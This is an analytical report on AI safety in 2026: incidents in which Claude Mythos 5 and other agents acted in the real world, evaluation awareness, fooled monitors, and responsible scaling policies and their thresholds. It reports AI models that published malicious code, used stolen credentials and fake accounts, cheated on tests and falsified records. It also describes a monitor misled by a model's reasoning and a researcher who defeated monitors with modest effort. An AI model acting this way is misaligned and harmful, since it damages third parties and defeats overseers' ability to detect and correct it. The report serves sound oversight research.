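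In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic concedes that its checks before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

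A less serious group of cases followed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around access limits. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

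The UK's AISI had a similar problem when it tested Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The tendency to cheat is not confined to one developer's models. Platformer reports that in another AISI study of hacking tests, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time.

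### Evaluation awareness

Developers have responded by writing new propensity tests, but a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is in a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognises a share $q$ of its tests and misbehaves at a rate of $r_1$ in those and $r_0$ in the rest. The rate that evaluators observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_0$$

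Suppose a model misbehaves 80% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises no tests, evaluators will see the model misbehave 80% of the time. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 62.5% of the tests, they will see misbehaviour only 30% of the time, and the successor will look much safer than it is.

Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents as tests. In one of them, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Either better training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated could explain the whole improvement, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which was the cause.

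Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The newer models took harmful actions in Anthropic's tests only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have been more careful if they had thought the harm was real. Such tests would exaggerate the danger if models could reliably tell a simulation from reality, but Mythos 5 repeatedly called the real internet a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic replayed the incident with clearer evidence, the model admitted that real harm was more likely but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's new monitors, which accepted that the setting was simulated and would have missed the incident.

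Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The report relied partly on direct assessments of Anthropic's models and partly on experience with earlier ones, and it listed a weakness in each. Evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic thinks, which would undermine the assessments. Propensities may also change suddenly as models grow, in which case experience with earlier models would be a poor guide to newer ones.

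In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was brief and used only Anthropic's own document, though Anthropic gave them a fuller version than the public one. Examples in that version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

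If the risk is judged to be low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, that judgement may not hold as models become more capable. Time horizons were doubling every few months in 2026, so an assessment of models from July could soon be out of date. A better propensity test would help, but only if it worked on models that can tell when they are being tested.

### A warning shot or a security failure

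OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

Cotra went further, writing that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", Platformer reports. In the scenario she had in mind, agents would take over an AI company first. She compared the attack with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or opened answer files. She thought another jump of that size in cooperation, ambition and deception might lead agents to set up a hidden deployment inside a developer and keep it running. She expected the leading agents to be able to do this within six months, or by about the end of February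 2027.

This is an extrapolation from two points, and part of the increase between them came from the setting. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test with many impossible tasks and given them a shared service, so the number that joined in is a poor measure of how much the models' propensities had changed. The setting explains less well why the agents were willing to adopt each other's goals and worked so hard to falsify records. Their break-in at OpenAI's research cluster also shows that agents can get into a developer's own systems.

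Security specialists have mostly seen the same events as a failure to take basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, propose a middle ground between the specialists and the AI safety community. They agree with the specialists that OpenAI protected its systems poorly and that known methods would have prevented the attack. They also accept that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs research and regulation. But they expect extra spending on control, meaning security measures designed for AI agents, to achieve more than extra spending on alignment. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies are run, so that staff use the existing tools.

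Kapoor and Narayanan don't think rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They would deal with specific dangers one at a time, starting with hacking, which agents can carry out on their own. They also see the attack as support for their view that AI's dangers grow gradually. The agents' behaviour became public, and drew a strong reaction, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. If that pattern holds, incident records should keep giving warning before the most serious harm occurs. Kapoor and Narayanan admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing models.

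Good evidence supports investing in control. OpenAI's production safeguards greatly reduced the dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught similar behaviour in its tests. There is less reason to expect future warnings to be as visible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI noticed anything, and Anthropic needed months to find some of its own incidents. METR (2026) reported in June that one of its researchers, playing a misbehaving model inside Anthropic, had disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately, so for now a model that has to plan in writing would find it much harder to do the same. That protection depends on models continuing to write out their plans in text humans can read.

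## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

OpenAI's agents became dangerous by straying from their task, but agents assigned to AI research can also create danger by doing it well. Faster research brings new models sooner, which leaves developers and governments less time to act on a warning about biology, hacking or loss of control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for this acceleration. On 10 November 2026 the company declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

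### Two ways to meet the threshold

Under the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. One is to build a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

The other concerns the pace of progress. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which its models improve, and if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling. A doubling means making two years of progress, at the baseline rate, in one year. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Hiring more people or buying more chips doesn't count as AI's contribution. The trend must also seem likely to speed up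 progress even more if it continues.

Anthropic can at least try to test whether a particular model can replace staff, but no test of a single model can measure pace, which is a property of a whole series of models. The word "expect" also means that a forecast can meet the threshold before any measurement does.

The policy distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity. If AI lets researchers write an experiment's code in half the time, they still have to wait for the chips to run it, and many experiments lead nowhere. Productivity therefore has to more than double before progress doubles, so surveys of staff productivity are a poor substitute for measuring progress.

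### Task tests and staff surveys

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on such a survey to argue that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the main evidence as Anthropic's own tests of AI research skill, its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how its staff used the model. Most of this evidence was not public.

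In its original review in May 2026, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could automate it.

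METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of automation suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research on its own in key fields. METR asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators.

Tests of individual research tasks were becoming less useful at about the same time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Once models are this far ahead of people on a task, a higher score is little evidence of whether they could take over the rest of a researcher's job.

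The rest of the job includes deciding which experiments are worth running. To test this, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The comparison favours the models, since Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision could have been better, but it can still show improvement from one model to the next.

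Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that readers couldn't tell what the question was or how long people had spent answering it.

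Code output is a less subjective measure, though not necessarily a better one. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold increase. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. But the calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with it.

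By the summer, there was decent evidence that AI was making Anthropic's researchers more productive, but none of it measured whether the company's models were improving twice as fast.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the following day, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic put more weight on leading indicators of its pace, and wrote in the public version that these pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had come from causes other than AI, but believed its models had since become a key factor.

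METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

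METR was right about this. The public wording was literally true, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 4's bioweapons result, which was about 10% below its threshold, as too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, but it did not apply a similar margin in August 2026.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called the "early warning threshold", though according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Outsiders waited 83 days after the risk report to learn how close the figure was to the threshold.

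### The slope of the scores

METR published its own study of the acceleration the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks on it, from August to the end of October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment. It relied on Anthropic's records of the unreleased models and did not ask to try the models itself.

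The main public measure uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. METR divided the slope of the later scores by the slope of the earlier ones, as Anthropic had done in April. METR set the break between the two periods at October 2025 and started the earlier period in March 2024.

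METR estimates this ratio, $R$, at 1.9, which implies nearly two years of progress at the old rate in the last year. Several other figures show how uncertain the estimate is:

| Analysis | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

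The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Even if that were the only uncertainty, the true ratio would be about as likely to be below 2 as above it. The wider range, which extends down to hardly any acceleration, comes mostly from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

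METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before October 2025.

METR's study solves one problem with the estimates that followed Mythos Preview in April, which relied on release dates and largely on a single model. It dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, and it included models the company never released. Mowshowitz notes that adding these internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, Mythos Preview could have been a one-off jump followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models make a lasting change more likely, though they can't rule out a slow baseline.

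### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A faster pace counts under Anthropic's policy only if AI plausibly drives a substantial part of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It calls this a guess with substantial uncertainty.

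The interviews support both kinds of explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

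AI's share matters because of the two baselines in the policy. Suppose AI accounts for a share $a$ of the increase above the old pace. Without AI, Anthropic would still be moving at $1 + (1-a)(R-1)$ times the old pace, so AI multiplies the current pace by

$$\frac{R}{1 + (1-a)(R-1)}$$

With METR's figures of $R = 1.9$ and $a = 0.8$, this is $1.9 / 1.18 \approx 1.6$. Anthropic would have almost doubled its historical pace, but its pace would be only about 60% faster than it could manage without AI. With the same 80% share, $R$ would have to be about 2.7 for AI alone to double the pace. That is inside METR's interval but well above its main estimate. A company can therefore reach different verdicts from the same data, depending on how strictly it compares its progress with a world without AI.

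### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

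The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same. But the redactions mostly covered the leading indicators, which are the algorithmic measures and forecasts that bear on the next models. The AECI slope, which remained public, describes models that Anthropic had already built, so it gives a later warning.

METR could say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even full access might not have settled the matter, because METR describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion.

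### From doubled progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates by how much. Cotra did not take part in METR's study or see the unredacted version.

The calculation has two steps. The first treats a model's overall capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. Growth rates of a product add, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Let $s$ be the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. To double the total, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

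$$x = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

$x$ is 2.5 if algorithms supplied two-thirds of earlier progress and 3 if they supplied half. Cotra considers a range of about 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step calculates how much labour must speed up to make algorithmic progress $x$ times faster. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic model, algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour when experimental compute is fixed. Labour therefore has to speed up by a factor of $x^2$, which gives a range from $2^2 = 4$ to $3^2 = 9$.

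Cotra thinks the current figure may be higher still, at around 10, because each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. Human staff numbers are growing at about their old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the faster pace. A tenfold speed-up means that each researcher reads, thinks and writes ten times as fast. This is more than a tenfold increase in staff would achieve, because a team of ten has to coordinate its work.

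The result is very sensitive to the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. The necessary speed-up would be only about 3 to 5 times if labour had twice the weight of experiments, but 8 to 27 times if experiments had twice the weight of labour. The result is just as sensitive to the starting figure. With METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers instead of the doubling, the same two steps give about 2.6 to 3.2 times.

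Cotra finds some support in informal polls at Anthropic, where staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. These polls are weak evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR, which had criticised a more formal survey in May, treated the results as very loose. The polls also don't measure how much of the company's research each person's work represents. Comparing the result with the median of 4 in March is more useful, because it suggests a real increase even if both figures are too high.

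Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, and warns that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. The labour calculation doesn't establish this forecast, because it only estimates how much AI must be helping now. The forecast also depends on each gain in research speed producing another gain at least as large. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

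### Success rates on delegated tasks

A more direct measure of AI's part in the work is how often it finishes the tasks staff give it. Anthropic tracks this for coding sessions, counting a session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer should look like, the success rate rose from 26% in November 2025 to 76% in May 2026.

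Unlike a survey, this measure doesn't depend on people's impressions of their own productivity, and unlike the AECI, it covers work the company needed. It is also a leading indicator of progress, because agents do the work before it results in a better model. But the success rate depends on which tasks people delegate. It will understate the gains if researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, and overstate them if researchers learn to avoid the tasks that agents usually fail. Another Claude model judges whether each session succeeded, so its mistakes also affect the result.

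The success rate nearly tripled, but the pace of research may have risen much less. If tasks of this kind make up half of a researcher's time, and a completed task saves all the time it would have taken, a 26% success rate lets the researcher work 1.15 times as fast. A 76% rate gives a speed-up of 1.6, and even 100% would give only 2. Real savings would be smaller because someone has to check the results, though agents can also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. These figures are well below Cotra's factor of 4 to 9, but they don't contradict it, because the half is only an assumption and the calculation leaves out help on tasks that Claude doesn't finish alone. Still, to reach even a factor of 4 through completed tasks, Claude would have to save researchers three-quarters of their time.

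Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data on research that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and would plausibly have almost automated it by the end of that year. Those dates depend on the recent pace continuing.

### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic announced its decision about the threshold in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

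On 10 November Anthropic wrote that it had determined it met the threshold. Its grounds were the company's overall pace and its expectations for later models, not the observed performance of any model it already had. It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and kept the admission about noticing an acceleration late. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

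In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic stated that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of its research staff. This is compatible with the filing because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. Suppose Anthropic's current models make its research 1.7 times as fast, and it expects the next ones to raise that to 2.2. Then no current model has doubled the speed of research, but Anthropic expects a doubling, and under its policy that expectation is enough to meet the threshold.

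Writing the rule this way makes sense because a benchmark score appears only after researchers have made an improvement, trained a model with it and tested the result, and one high score isn't enough to establish a trend. In the simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling in the pace of progress took two to three months to detect from benchmark scores. If faster research also took five months to produce a finished model, the change would show up in the trend seven or eight months late. By then the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in about 15 months. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators".

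The actual delay was longer. METR dates the change of pace to October 2025, and its estimate came out 13 months later. Anthropic had published signs of an acceleration in April 2026, with Mythos Preview, but attributed the acceleration to human research. Its slope ratio at the time was 1.86 if the faster period began with Opus 4.5, very close to METR's later figure. The faster pace was therefore visible after about six months, and most of the remaining delay came from working out whether it would last and whether AI was the cause.

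Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and cites one forecast that AI would speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The 1.6 implied by METR's 80% guess is well above these forecasts. METR's figure of 1.9 is not comparable because it covers the total speedup, not just the part due to AI.

### Deciding on an expectation

A rule triggered only by observation will nearly always take effect late for this danger, so it is sensible to let expectation trigger it too. Acting on expectation has also worked before, when Anthropic had safeguards ready for Claude Opus 4 because it had expected it might need them.

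The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a score. METR could recalculate 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, but the filing doesn't state which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not describe them. The rule also gives the company wide discretion. It could declare the threshold met on a hunch, or put off the decision for months by expecting slightly less acceleration from its next model.

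A dated forecast would remove much of this discretion. For example, Anthropic could state that it expects the AECI slope over the following year to be at least twice the old one, and specify what share of the increase it would attribute to AI. Evaluators could then classify the warning as a hit or a false alarm once the scores were available. Without such a forecast, almost any outcome would be compatible with the November determination.

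Under Anthropic's policy, the determination also means that a set of plans applies. The company aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical AI development work and uses AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Zinner links this to another risk in the prospectus, that the company may lose sight of processes that have become too difficult for people to understand and control. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. It has stricter recommendations for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the filing of 10 November, it said that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

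## How scaling policies combine measurement and forecasts

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based partly on what it expected from future models. Its scaling policy has included forecasts since 2023, but at first it did not require the company to act on them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU also combine tests with forecasts, but they differ in what a developer must do in response to each.

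### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its policy in September 2023. The company committed to testing a model every time the model's effective compute grew fourfold, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips, is roughly the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same ability without improved methods.

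Because a model could become dangerous between tests, Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold buffer. A model that only just avoids triggering a test is at about a sixth of the dangerous level. By the next test it has grown fourfold, to about 67% of that level, so training can continue by another factor of 1.5 while evaluators finish their work.

How long that takes depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses ninefold growth in effective compute a year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months and the remaining factor of 1.5 takes about 2.2 months. If the pace doubles, evaluators have 1.1 months to finish.

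Under the 2023 policy, if a model triggered a test and protections against theft of its weights were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if it found the test too cautious. Otherwise it first had to define the next safety level and put its protections in place. If a released model turned out to be more capable than it had appeared in testing, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers. Staff also had to forecast each model's capabilities before training, but only to inform executives and the board.

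In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a specific buffer size. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve the tests. Finally, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

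Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which covered the release of Claude Opus 4, made forecasting part of the case that a model did not need stronger safeguards. Staff had to estimate how much elicitation would improve by the next round of tests and how the model would then score. If they could not make the case, as with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards. For a model just under the threshold, the company could also allow less than the usual fourfold growth before the next safeguards were ready. These forecasts replaced the buffer, but they were informal, and Anthropic described the methods behind them as open research questions.

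Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended the company's unilateral commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had previously promised to stop development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research on leading models.

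*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, predicted that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people. It pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. This describes the earlier text fairly, but Anthropic no longer promises to pause when competitors carry on, which is when such a promise matters most.

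Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models past its threshold for automated research. The first is when it has a clear lead over all competitors, and the second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Neither seems to apply at the end of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so Anthropic would struggle to show a clear lead. In its policy, Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to the company.

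Anthropic's main regular duty is now to publish a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. A report can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so its evidence could be seven months old when the next report appears. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow almost fourfold in those seven months. The separate analyses should cover the largest changes, though Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

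Version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy does not name any incident that would require a new assessment. Anthropic searched its records after the Hugging Face attack and published what it found, but its policy did not require it to.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI normally tests models it plans to release. It also tests a model still in development if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. A forecast can therefore lead OpenAI to test a model earlier, and the test result determines which safeguards the model needs.

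OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improving AI includes a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Waiting for the lagging indicator would be risky, because three months at that pace would bring as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace.

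Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, defines critical capability levels and "early warning evaluations". Each evaluation has an alert threshold, which should flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. To set this threshold, Google DeepMind has to forecast how fast the capability will grow. In the first version, it planned to run tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the February 2025 version, it commits only to regular tests. Without a stated interval and growth rate, outsiders can't check whether the alert would come early enough.

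The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has the most explicit forecasting requirement. Signatories must sort systemic risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They must also include a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, weak elicitation, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Signatories send the forecasts to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish their frameworks in full, so the public may never learn how accurate the forecasts were.

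The policies give each kind of evidence a different role:

| Policy | What a measurement triggers | What a forecast triggers | What an incident triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | a pause in training if protections are not ready | nothing binding | no new sales if a released model proves more capable than tests showed |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | stronger safeguards, or a pause if they are not ready | stronger safeguards if Anthropic can't rule out a crossing | prepared responses to security breaches and severe jailbreaks |
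| Anthropic, July 2026 | a new risk analysis and planned safeguards | the threshold for AI-accelerated research | nothing specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | safeguards before release or during development | tests during development | possible review of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | a response plan | the position of the alert threshold | possible changes to the safety case |
| EU Code, July 2025 | mitigation if the risk is unacceptable | a dated estimate for the next risk tier | a report to regulators, and possibly a review of the framework |

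Under the EU Code, near misses can also prompt a review, including those involving similar models from other developers. This is the most useful incident rule of the group, but it depends on someone recognising a near miss, which OpenAI's staff largely failed to do in May and June 2026.

### The arithmetic of a safety buffer

If a capability doubles every $d$ months, a model now at level $L_0$ will be followed after $T$ months by one at

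$$L_T = L_0 \times 2^{T/d}$$

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours. Its best model is at 16 hours, and it plans to test again in six months. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, its models will have reached 29 hours by then, which is still below the threshold. If it doubles every four months, they will have reached 45 hours and passed the threshold before the test.

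To stay below the threshold until a test six months away, a model must now be below 55% if the slower trend holds and below 35% if the faster one does. The developer can also test sooner. For a model now at 40%, the next test can be about nine months away on the slower trend but just over five months away on the faster one.

This calculation works for a quantity such as a time horizon, which starts at zero and has grown exponentially, but not for most test scores. A model that answers 40% of a set of virology questions is not necessarily 40% of the way to being able to help someone make a weapon.

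Both the current level and the growth rate are uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 170 to 729 minutes, corresponds to a standard error of about 0.54 doublings. For the trend, suppose that the capability grows by 0.196 doublings a month with a standard error of 0.054. This puts the four-month and seven-month doubling times one standard error either side of the central rate. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the forecast is

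$$s_T = \sqrt{s_m^2 + (s_g T)^2}$$

where $s_m$ is the error in the latest measurement and $s_g$ is the error in the monthly growth rate. The error in the measurement stays the same however far ahead the developer looks, while the error in the trend grows every month:

| Months ahead | Error from the measurement (doublings) | Error from the trend (doublings) | Trend's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
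| 2 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 4% |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 50% |
| 24 | 0.54 | 1.29 | 85% |

With these figures, measurement error adds more uncertainty to forecasts of less than ten months, and error in the estimated trend adds more to longer forecasts. Halving the test's error would make a two-month forecast about 47% more precise but a two-year forecast only 6% more precise. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month should therefore focus on improving its tests, while one planning security work that will take two years needs a better estimate of the trend.

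The errors require a much larger buffer. At the central growth rate, the model at 40% would reach about 91% after six months, with roughly a 41% chance of having crossed the threshold. To reduce that chance to 5%, the model would have to start at about 22%.

The 22% alert level still assumes smooth progress, but Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. Allowing for another jump of that size lowers the alert level to about 8%. On average, a model at 8% would still be 18 months away from the threshold, so a developer that acted on this alert would usually put its safeguards in place long before it needed them.

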